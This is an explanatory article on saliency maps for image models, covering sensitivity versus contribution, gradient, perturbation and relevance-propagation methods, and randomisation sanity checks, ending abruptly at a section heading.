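# Saliency maps as explanations for image models, and how learned agents take them as input

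## What a saliency map shows

A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an image a score for how much it mattered to one output of a trained model. People usually view the map as a heat map, with the scores shown as colours over the picture. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes heat maps as the most prevalent form among explanations that mark parts of an image. Saliency maps are in demand because people can't tell why a classifier labelled a photograph "cat" by reading its millions of learned weights, which have no obvious individual meaning. A saliency map offers a partial answer by showing where in the photograph the evidence lay. Some researchers also pass the map to a second trained model as input, which doesn't require anyone to view it.

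### Images, classifiers and gradients

A program represents a photograph as an array of numbers with three dimensions: height, width and channels. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue, and all the numbers for one colour make up a channel. A colour photograph 224 pixels high and 224 pixels wide is therefore an array of 150,528 numbers.

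A classifier takes this array and computes a score, or logit, for each class it has learned to recognise. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total of the exponentials. The distinction matters for explanations because a class's probability can change when its own score does not. For example, if a two-class classifier gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 3, the probability of "cat" is about 0.88. If a change to the image lowers only the dog score, to 1, the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.98. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this as the reason for using raw scores when searching for images that score highly for a given class. It defines its saliency maps on the same scores.

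Many classifiers compute their scores using convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A 3 × 3 filter has 9 weights for a greyscale image and 27 for a colour image, which has three channels. The output is a new grid, with large numbers where the image resembles the pattern in the weights. A convolutional network stacks many of these layers, and because each grid keeps the layout of the image, a number deep in the network still corresponds to a region of the image.

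The gradient of a class score gives, for each number in the image, the rate at which the score would change if that number changed slightly and the others stayed the same. Software computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the network, so using it to make a saliency map takes little compute.

### One image, one model, one output

Simonyan and colleagues framed the problem as ranking an image's pixels by their influence on the score a trained network gives a chosen class, and later work kept this framing. The image, class and network must all be fixed first, because changing any of them can change the map.

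Of the choices behind a saliency map, the class is the easiest to vary. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) made maps for two classes from one photograph of a cat and a dog. Their method, which produces a coarse map from a late convolutional layer, marked only the cat for the class "tiger cat" and only the dog for the class "boxer". Guided backpropagation, an earlier technique that modifies the gradient to bring out fine detail, gave nearly identical maps for the two classes. So a map captioned "evidence for boxer" was made for that class but may not show evidence specific to it.

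Two models can produce different saliency maps for the same image. In the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) trained two small networks to tell cats from automobiles. For one network, every training photograph of an automobile had a white 5 × 5 square in the top-left corner. The other network was trained without the square. Birchfield then computed gradient maps from both networks for the same test photographs, all of which had the square. The brightest point of the map fell inside the square 96% of the time for the network trained with it, and never for the other network.

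A saliency map can also explain outputs other than class scores. Selvaraju and colleagues explained single words in a generated caption and answers to questions about a picture. With newer architectures, it can be hard to say what a map explains. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) reviews methods for vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process the patches as a sequence. Some of these methods compute an importance score for each patch, while others display the network's attention weights or activations. Any of these arrays can produce a plausible heat map, but the maps do not necessarily explain the same thing.

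### Sensitivity and contribution

The word "mattered" in the definition is ambiguous. It could mean that the score is sensitive to a pixel or that the pixel contributes to the score. In a model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, f(x) = w·x, a black pixel with value 0 and weight 3 has a sensitivity of 3, because brightening it by one unit raises the score by 3. But it supplies 3 × 0 = 0 of the present score, so its contribution is 0. A bright pixel with value 200 and weight 0.1 has a sensitivity of only 0.1 but a contribution of 20. A map of sensitivities therefore ranks the black pixel far above the bright one, while a map of contributions reverses the order, and both maps are correct.

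*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same point with an investment example. A linear model predicts total capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The next dollar should go into the second investment, which returns almost ten times as much. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from the first. The gradients give the return on each additional dollar, but calculating how much each investment contributed to the total also requires the amounts invested.

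Outside linear models, the two readings, sensitivity and contribution, can disagree completely. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) uses the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point where both inputs are 0. The output there is 1, all of it from the cosine, but a small change to x₂ has no first-order effect on the output, while a small change to x₁ changes it by about the same amount. Sensitivity is measured in score per unit of brightness and contribution in score, so only contributions can meaningfully be added up and compared with the score.

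The map of Simonyan and colleagues is a sensitivity map. They motivated it with a linear score, S = w·I + b, where the size of each weight in w gives the importance of its pixel in the image I, and then treated a deep network as roughly linear near one image. They also interpreted a large gradient as marking a pixel that needs the least change to affect the score the most. Because they dropped the gradient's sign, their map does not distinguish pixels where extra brightness would raise the score from pixels where it would lower it.

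A pixel's contribution can only be measured relative to some reference value, which was zero in the example above. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) explains this for the simplest contribution method, which multiplies each input by its gradient. In a linear model, the product is exactly the input's contribution. In other models, the sum of the products approximates the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for an input of all zeros. An input close to zero gets a score close to zero whatever its gradient.

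The black pixel's contribution is therefore 0 partly because black happens to be stored as 0. Many networks receive images with the average already subtracted, as Simonyan and colleagues' network did. If the average value is 100, the same black pixel enters the model as −100 and contributes −300, while its sensitivity is still 3. The reference image that stands for missing information is called the baseline. Black is a common choice, on the grounds that near-black pixels are often uninformative background, but this seems a poor assumption for a photograph of a black cat.

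How much the choice of reading matters depends on the model. Higgs and colleagues measured it on a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. Signed scores from the plain gradient were almost uncorrelated with those from input-times-gradient and its relatives, with coefficients between −0.08 and 0.02. Ignoring the signs raised the correlation to at most 0.35. A three-variable system is very different from a photograph, so these figures may not carry over to image models, but they are a reason not to treat one reading as an approximation of the other.

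Papers often confuse a pixel's contribution to the model's output with the output's sensitivity to that pixel. For example, *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* lists SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, among methods that estimate each pixel's contribution. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* more accurately classes it as a sensitivity method.

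### What one score per pixel leaves out

Even a saliency map that is right about every pixel shows only which parts of the image mattered to the prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that their coarse map easily located a cat in an image but left it unclear why the network had chosen "tiger cat" over another kind of cat. The cat's stripes, pointed ears and fur colour all occupy the same region. A finer map that highlights the stripes narrows the possibilities, but the viewer still has to supply the concept of a stripe.

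*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* includes a synthetic task where the right answer is known. The images contain square and circular frames, and the class depends on the balance between them. Pixels in the two kinds of frame push the output in opposite directions, so whether a pixel counts for or against a class depends on its neighbours. A perfect contribution map would give the two kinds of frame opposite signs, but it would not show that the sign depends on whether the pixel is part of a square or a circle.

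A saliency map gives each pixel a single score, so it can't fully represent interactions between pixels. Suppose a model's output is the product of two pixel values, both equal to 1. Setting either pixel or both to 0 lowers the output by 1. Scores of 1 each match the effect of removing one pixel but add up to 2 for the pair, while scores of ½ each add up correctly for the pair but understate the effect of removing one. No two scores fit all the cases. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that, for five common methods, the scores add up correctly for groups of pixels of every size only if the model behaves linearly.

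They also found the effect on handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, one method removed each pixel separately and recorded the drop in the model's score. Another, integrated gradients, averaged the gradient along a path from a baseline to the image. Integrated gradients put high values on the empty middle of the digit, which looks like a mistake. When the researchers deleted pixels in order of their values on each map, starting with the highest, the map from separate removals made the model's score drop faster at first, but integrated gradients did better after about 20 deletions. Apparently the emptiness of the whole middle area matters to the result, even though any single pixel there hardly does.

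### Other maps with the same name

Two other research traditions use the term "saliency map". In studies of human vision, it means a map of where people look in an image, which researchers record with an eye tracker or train a model to predict. In computer vision, it can also mean a map of the objects that stand out from their surroundings, which a program may cut out or process first. Both kinds of map describe the image or people's reaction to it, and neither requires a classifier.

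A map that explains a model can differ from both a map of human gaze and a map of the objects in the image. For Birchfield's photographs with the white square, the gaze map and the object map would be the same whichever network someone later ran on the image. Only the explanatory map moves to the corner, as it should, because one of the networks had learned to rely on the corner.

The overlap is still large enough to be useful, which probably helps the confusion persist. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, and they used their maps to locate objects in a public competition. Because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they added a step that spread the marked region to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Their method failed on 46.4% of test images. The winning system, which unlike theirs had learned from marked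 object locations, failed on 29.9%.

Researchers have fed all three kinds of map to networks, and the descriptions can sound alike. *Saliency for Fine-grained Object Recognition in Domains with Scarce Training Data* (2018) describes the most direct method, appending the map to the colour image as a fourth channel. *Top-Down Saliency Detection Driven by Visual Classification* (2017) does the same with the output of a saliency detector, a network that produces a map directly from the photograph. *Hallucinating Saliency Maps for Fine-Grained Image Classification for Limited Data Domains* (2020) trains part of the classifier to generate a map of locations useful for classification, and justifies the map's low resolution by citing the coarse visual cues that direct human attention. None of these maps explains the output of an existing classifier, so the papers are evidence that networks can take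 a map as input together with an image, but much weaker evidence about whether explanations are useful inputs.

### The base model and the agent

When the map does explain a model, that model is distinct from the one that receives the map as input. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) call the model being explained the base model and the model that receives the explanation the agent. They wanted a cheap way to decide which explanations to test on people, so they trained agents on the information a study participant would see and measured how often the agents answered correctly.

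In one experiment, the researchers used a dog-breed classifier as the base model, which they could corrupt by randomising the breed labels before training. A second neural network, the agent, received photographs of dogs together with the base model's saliency maps and had to decide whether the base model had learned from wrong labels. The agent was trained on examples that included the correct answer. When tested on new examples, it did not do much better than guessing with the maps.

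This question is about the base model as a whole, so the answer is the same for every photograph run through that model. For such questions, Chen and colleagues use many different base models and recommend giving the agent a set of images and maps at a time, since a single image may not hold enough information.

Chen and colleagues describe saliency maps as heat maps in which larger values mean a larger contribution, but the maps they tried included the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity. A person who reads that description could misread a gradient map. The agent receives the map as numbers, without colours or a description, and learns whatever pattern connects those numbers to the answers in its training examples. That pattern would probably no longer hold if someone later replaced the gradients with contributions, even where the two heat maps look much the same to a person.

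## How saliency maps are computed

Gradient methods compute a saliency map by working backwards from the class score through the network's layers to the pixels, so they need access to the model's weights. Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and record how the score changes, so they need only the model's outputs. The computation either kind needs is easiest to count in passes through the network. A forward pass computes the scores from an image, and a backward pass, which takes about as long, computes a gradient from a score.

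### The plain gradient

The map of Simonyan and colleagues takes one pass in each direction. The forward pass gives the class score S, and the backward pass gives its gradient w = ∂S/∂I at the image I. The gradient has the same shape as the image, so a colour photograph yields three numbers for each pixel. The last step reduces these to one number per pixel:

Mᵢⱼ = max(|w(i, j, red)|, |w(i, j, green)|, |w(i, j, blue)|)

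If a pixel's gradient is 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue, its score is 0.7, the largest absolute value. This step discards the sign and the fact that the value came from green. The finished map for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 numbers, one per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues' network classified each photograph from ten cropped and mirrored copies, so they made a map for each copy and averaged the ten.

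Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that whether to drop the gradient's sign depends on the images. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class. In photographs, absolute values gave clearer pictures, possibly because the sign there depends on the background. A dark ball on a bright background gets a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, although both are evidence for "ball". They also found that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest. Unless the program caps these, for example at the 99th percentile, the heat map can be almost entirely black.

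### Saturation and gradient × input

The gradient describes the score's slope at the image and nowhere else, which can badly understate an input's importance. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Most convolutional networks apply it after each layer. Here f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map gives the network's only input a score of 0, even though changing that input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation. An image classifier may behave similarly when a photograph contains so much evidence of fur that a little more or less makes no difference.

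The formula for gradient × input, the simplest of the contribution methods, is:

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

The symbol ⊙ means position-by-position multiplication. The method needs the same two passes as the plain gradient and keeps the sign. Adding the three colour products gives one score per pixel. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write that the product can address saturation, but it doesn't in this example, because 2 × 0 is 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a smoother case, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The output rises by about 0.993 from x = 0 to x = 1, but the gradient and the product at x = 1 are both about 0.034.

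Maps from gradient × input tend to look sharper than plain gradient maps, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. A black and white edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient map has none.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids saturation by taking gradients at many points between a baseline x′ and the image x. It scales the image up from the baseline in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in each input:

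IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying that average by the change in the input gives 2 × ½ = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. As α goes from 0 to 1, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over all inputs of the gradient times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Integrating each term in that sum gives one input's score, and integrating the whole sum gives the total change in the output.

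For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w at every point on the path from the baseline x′ to the input x, so the average gradient is also w. Integrated gradients therefore gives (x − x′) ⊙ w, which is gradient × input when the baseline is zero. The second version of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* mistakenly gives (x − x′) ⊙ w/2 because its integral includes an extra factor of α. These halved scores violate completeness because they add up to only half of f(x) − f(x′).

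A program can't evaluate the integral exactly for a deep network, so it averages the gradients at m evenly spaced points. With m = 1, the only point is the image itself, and the method reduces to gradient × input when the baseline is zero. In the saturation example, 5 points give 0.8 and 25 points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′) and adding steps if they don't. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so a map can take hundreds of times as long as a plain gradient.

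Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the pixels. In the earlier example, the model's output is the product of two pixel values, both pixels are 1, and the baseline is 0. The straight line from the baseline to the image gives each pixel ½. A path that raises the first pixel to 1 and then the second gives the first 0 and the second 1, because raising the first pixel changes nothing while the second is still at 0. The scores add up to 1 in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

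The straight line also has the practical drawback of introducing fine texture and noise at the same rate as the main shapes, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. Because deep networks are very sensitive to fine-grained changes, erratic gradients from the early part of the path can appear as speckle in the map. Their method uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, to split the difference between image and baseline into components. The path then adds these components from largest to smallest. In natural images, the largest components tend to hold the broad shapes.

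Kim and colleagues' scores still add up to f(x) − f(x′), and in their tests on image classifiers the maps had less noise than those from earlier path methods. They also prove that each intermediate image recovers as much of the difference as its complexity allows, which makes their ordering optimal in that respect. They acknowledge that this proof concerns only the images on the path, and that whether the scores are more faithful to the model would have to be tested by experiment.

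### Choosing the baseline

A black baseline gives the pixels of a black cat a score of 0, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is 0 there. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the map's scores divide up the prediction itself. They define the method for outputs between 0 and 1, such as probabilities, and report that black images give outputs near zero. Raw class scores have no natural zero, so with them it is safer to say that the map's scores divide up the difference between the image's output and the baseline's. A near-zero output isn't enough. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph of a microscope could bring its "elephant" score to zero, but using the altered photograph as a baseline would put traces of the microscope in the map. Sundararajan and colleagues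 therefore also ask that the baseline contain no signal. An image of random noise would qualify as well as a black one, but black may give cleaner edges.

Sarpong and Commey list other baselines. One is the average of the training images, which is a uniform grey for ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. In networks that receive images with the average already subtracted, a baseline of zeros is also roughly grey, even where the method is described as using black. Another option is a blurred copy of the photograph, which keeps the broad colours and removes the detail. Expected Gradients draws a random training image as the baseline for each sample and averages the results, so that no single colour is always hidden.

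The choice of baseline can greatly change an Integrated Gradients map. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which a zero baseline and an average baseline gave opposite signs to most input features, for the same model and image. They don't regard this as a defect, because using a different baseline means asking a different question. That seems right, but it means the map is hard to interpret unless the reader knows the baseline.

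### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps usually look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over areas that seem irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient varies too sharply between similar images to be meaningful at any single one, though they allowed that the scattered pixels might matter to the network. They gradually changed a photograph, keeping the change too small for a person to notice or for the network to misclassify the image. The gradient at one pixel still swung widely, even compared with the largest gradient in the image. This is plausible for a network built from ReLUs, because its gradient can jump whenever a unit switches on or off.

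SmoothGrad averages the jumps out by taking the mean of the gradient maps M from n noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + gᵢ), where each gᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues got the best results with σ at 10% to 20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest values. On a scale from 0 to 255, that is a standard deviation of about 25 to 50. They saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies, so a typical map takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. The averaging also works with other gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation.

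Smilkov and colleagues' formula for SmoothGrad averages the signed gradients over noisy copies of an image, while Sarpong and Commey's takes absolute values before averaging. If a pixel's gradient is 3 in half of the copies and −3 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 3. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose score for an image is the original model's average score over noisy copies of that image. The absolute average isn't the gradient of any smoothed model, and it can give a high value to a pixel whose gradient is unstable.

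Smoothing does little about saturation unless the noise is large. In the earlier example at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 takes the input below 1 only about four times in 10,000, so the average gradient is still almost 0. The evidence that SmoothGrad improves maps is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found its maps consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. They had no correct answer to compare the maps with, so the more coherent maps may not be more accurate.

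### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation gets a clean picture from a single backward pass by changing the pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, developed it to see which patterns activate individual units deep in a network. The change affects only the ReLUs. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU lets the returning signal through if its input was positive on the forward pass. An older technique, the deconvolutional network, ignores the forward pass and lets the signal through if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both:

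Rˡ = Rˡ⁺¹ if fˡ > 0 and Rˡ⁺¹ > 0, and otherwise Rˡ = 0

Here Rˡ⁺¹ is the signal arriving from the layer above, fˡ is the unit's activation on the forward pass and Rˡ is the signal it passes down. Suppose four units had forward inputs of 2, −1, 3 and −2 and receive signals of 0.5, 0.8, −0.4 and −0.6. Ordinary backpropagation passes on 0.5, 0, −0.4 and 0. The deconvolutional network passes on 0.5, 0.8, 0 and 0. Guided backpropagation passes on only the 0.5.

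The output is as detailed as the image and looks much sharper than a plain gradient map. But the rule discards negative signals at every ReLU, so most evidence against the class is lost before it reaches the input. Springenberg and colleagues note that the result isn't a true gradient. Its values therefore don't give the rate at which the class score would change or add up to a difference in the score. The method also fails the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues, because its maps hardly change when random weights replace the learned ones.

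### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer. That layer's output is a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to a different learned pattern. Selvaraju and colleagues chose it as a compromise, because its units respond to recognisable parts of objects but still keep track of position. The method first gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score y over the map's Z positions:

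αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one feature map has a value of 4 in its top-left cell, 0 elsewhere, and a weight of 0.5. Another has a value of 6 in its bottom-right cell, 0 elsewhere, and a weight of −0.5. Their weighted sum is 2 in the top-left cell and −3 in the bottom-right. The ReLU keeps the 2 and changes the −3 to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because they probably belong to other classes in the image. They found that maps made without this step sometimes marked more than the chosen class.

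Grad-CAM is one of the fastest methods because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but its heat map is only as detailed as the network's last convolutional grid. That grid is 14 × 14 in VGG, one of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, and 7 × 7 in many later networks, including the common ResNets. When a 7 × 7 map is stretched over a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Interpolation between cells makes the heat map look smooth but adds no information.

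Using an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that it made the maps much worse at separating classes. Their Guided Grad-CAM restores the detail by multiplying the stretched map by a guided backpropagation map, but that detail comes from a method whose maps barely depend on the trained weights.

Averaging the gradient over positions can also lose information. If a feature map has a value of 1 in two cells and the gradient is 1 in one of them and −1 in the other, the average gradient is 0 and the feature map contributes nothing. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying gradients and activations cell by cell before adding up the products. According to Sarpong and Commey, this makes the saliency map more faithful but somewhat less smooth.

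### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion is the simplest perturbation method. It slides a patch of a fixed colour over the image and records how far the class score drops at each position:

score of patch p = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

For a 224 × 224 image, a 32 × 32 patch that moves 16 pixels at a time has 169 positions, so the map takes 170 forward passes, including one for the original image. Occlusion avoids the saturation problem because it replaces the input instead of changing it slightly. In the earlier example, changing x from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1. The patch colour acts as a baseline, and the choice again matters, since changing x from 2 to 1 would have shown no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps look very similar to occlusion maps and take a small fraction of the computation.

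Covering one place at a time misses evidence that appears twice. If a photograph contains two dogs and either one is enough for the classifier, covering one dog barely changes the score, and both dogs look unimportant. RISE hides many places at once. It generates N random masks, runs the model on each masked image and gives each pixel the average score of the images in which it was visible:

score of pixel i = (1/(N × p)) × Σ f(x ⊙ zⁿ) × zⁿᵢ

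Here zⁿ is the nth mask, p is the probability that a mask leaves a given pixel visible, and N is the number of masks, often in the thousands. When the output is a probability, even an irrelevant pixel gets a positive score, roughly the average output over all the masks. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores on the same map.

LIME also hides random parts of the image, but it first divides the image into regions of similar colour, perhaps 50 of them. It then fits a linear model g that predicts the classifier's output from which regions are visible:

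minimise Σ π(z) × (f(x with mask z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) gives more influence to masked images that are close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated models. The coefficients of g become the regions' scores, so every pixel in a region gets the same value. The scores can change depending on how the program divides the image into regions, what colour it uses to fill the hidden ones, and how it defines "close".

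SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It considers every order in which the regions could be revealed, records how much the model's output changes when each region appears, and averages each region's changes over all the orders. In the photograph of two dogs, whichever dog appears first raises the output, so each gets half the credit, whereas occlusion gave both almost none. The regions' scores add up to the difference between the output for the full image and the output with every region hidden.

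An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of regions, which takes about 10¹⁵ forward passes for 50 regions. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, samples subsets and fits a linear model as LIME does, but with a specific π and no penalty.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients can divide the same total credit differently among the inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of 0, Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, while Shapley values assign ½ to each input. They say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

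### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, hides nothing and needs only one forward and one backward pass. It starts with the class score as a quantity of "relevance" at the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, repeating this until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, unit i below receives a share of unit j's relevance in proportion to what it contributed to j on the forward pass:

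Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

If a unit with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 4 and 2, it passes back 4 and 2. If the contributions were 4 and −1, it passes back 8 and −2, which still add up to 6. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With 4 and −3.9, the unit passes back 240 and −234. A common variant limits this by adding a small constant ε to the denominator, which is the sum of the contributions.

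Ancona and colleagues showed that the ε variant of LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input for a ReLU network without bias terms. In such networks, it therefore has the same weaknesses, including saturation. Other variants favour positive contributions or use different rules in different layers.

Since LRP follows the network's internal wiring, two networks that always give the same output can produce different maps. Sundararajan and colleagues construct such a pair:

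f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, networks f and g both output 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives both networks scores of 1.5 and −0.5, but LRP gives them different scores. Sarpong and Commey's survey lists LRP as unaffected by such differences between networks under its standard rules, but the counterexample shows that this isn't true in general.

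### Vision transformers

A vision transformer typically splits a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, arranged in a 14 × 14 grid. Pixel gradients, Integrated Gradients and the perturbation methods work on vision transformers without changes. Grad-CAM needs a grid of features, so a program must first arrange the patches' internal values back into the 14 × 14 layout.

Transformers also offer something that convolutional networks lack. In each layer, every patch position draws information from the others according to a set of attention weights that add up to 1. It is tempting to display these weights as a saliency map, but one layer's weights don't lead back to the image, because by the later layers each position already holds a mixture of many patches. Attention rollout follows the mixing through all L layers by multiplying their attention matrices together:

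rollout = Π (Aˡ + I)/2, for layers l = 1 to L

The identity matrix I accounts for the connection through which each position keeps its own content. If the position that the classifier reads gets 0.3 of its content from patch 5, and patch 5 got half of its content from patch 6 one layer earlier, then 0.15 of the content at the classifier's position came from patch 6 through patch 5.

Rollout needs one forward pass and no gradients. However, its formula does not include a class, so a photograph of a cat and a dog gets the same map whichever animal the user asks about. The formula also leaves out the rest of the network, including the layers that process each position's content after attention mixes the positions. Sarpong and Commey cite a broader objection to attention maps, that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction.

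A version of LRP for transformers addresses the first two problems. It starts from one class score and propagates relevance back through the attention layers and the other layers, keeping the total relevance constant at each step. The resulting map is specific to that class, but computing it requires a backward pass and rules tailored to the architecture.

### One map for each generated word

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the prompt and the answer so far. A saliency map can explain one of these probabilities, so an answer of 20 tokens has 20 maps. The map for "red" in "a red bus" may differ from the map for "bus". Each map treats the earlier words as fixed. Once the model has written "a red double-decker", those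 words may already make "bus" likely, so a faint map for "bus" wouldn't show that the bus in the image had no effect on the answer.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, argue that gradients are unreliable in models that take both an image and text, because the answer depends on how the two interact. They use perturbation instead. Their method divides the image into regions, keeps a set S of them and replaces the rest with a baseline image. The score of S is the probability the model gives the answer token for the resulting picture. A variant also gives a higher score to sets whose removal makes the answer less likely.

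Gu and colleagues build on an earlier greedy search, which adds whichever region raises the probability most and repeats until it has ranked them all. With 64 regions, this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 forward passes for one token, or 41,600 for an answer of 20 tokens. It can also miss regions that are useful only in combination. Their method, TRACE, looks directly for the best set of k regions. It samples random sets of that size, keeps the ones with the highest scores, and makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round. The number of passes depends on how many sets it samples, not on how many regions the image has.

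Gu and colleagues tested TRACE on cases where a model had wrongly answered "yes" to a question about an image. Applying the chosen mask to the image corrected the answer in 94% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and 96% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. This is good evidence that the selected regions influence the answer, at least for one-word answers from two small models. TRACE outputs a mask or a ranking instead of the graded scores that the other methods produce, so it can't show whether one region mattered twice as much as another.

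### The methods compared

The table assumes a 224 × 224 image and one class score or token. "Outputs only" means the method works without access to the model's weights.

| Method | Access needed | Passes for one map | Resolution | Signed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | Pixel | No, after taking absolute values |
| Gradient × input | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | Pixel | Yes |
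| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Usually 20–300 of each | Pixel | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | About 50 of each | Pixel | Only if it averages signed gradients |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients, with changed ReLU rules | 1 forward, 1 backward | Pixel | Yes, but with most negative evidence removed |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and their gradients | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | Often 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 | No |
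| Occlusion | Outputs only | 1 forward per patch position, plus 1 | Patch | Yes |
| RISE | Outputs only | Often thousands forward | Depends on the masks | No, for probabilities |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | Outputs only | 1 forward per sampled subset | Region | Yes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | All layers | 1 forward, 1 backward | Pixel | Depends on the rule |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | 1 forward | Patch, often 14 × 14 | No |
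| Relevance propagation for transformers | All layers | 1 forward, 1 backward | Patch | Depends on the rule |
| Greedy region search | Outputs only | 2,080 forward for 64 regions | Region | No, gives a ranking |
| TRACE | Outputs only | 1 forward per sampled set | Region | No, gives a mask |

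## Testing whether a map depends on the trained model

If a saliency map explains what a model has learned, it should change when the model loses what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea in 2018. In one, they replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, and in the other, they trained the model again on scrambled labels. Neither test requires knowing the correct map, which is unknown for most photographs.

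One of their examples shows why the tests are worth running. They took an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from skeletal X-rays and made a guided backpropagation map for one X-ray. They then replaced all the network's weights with random values and made the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, even though the second network retained nothing from training.

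### Scrambling the weights

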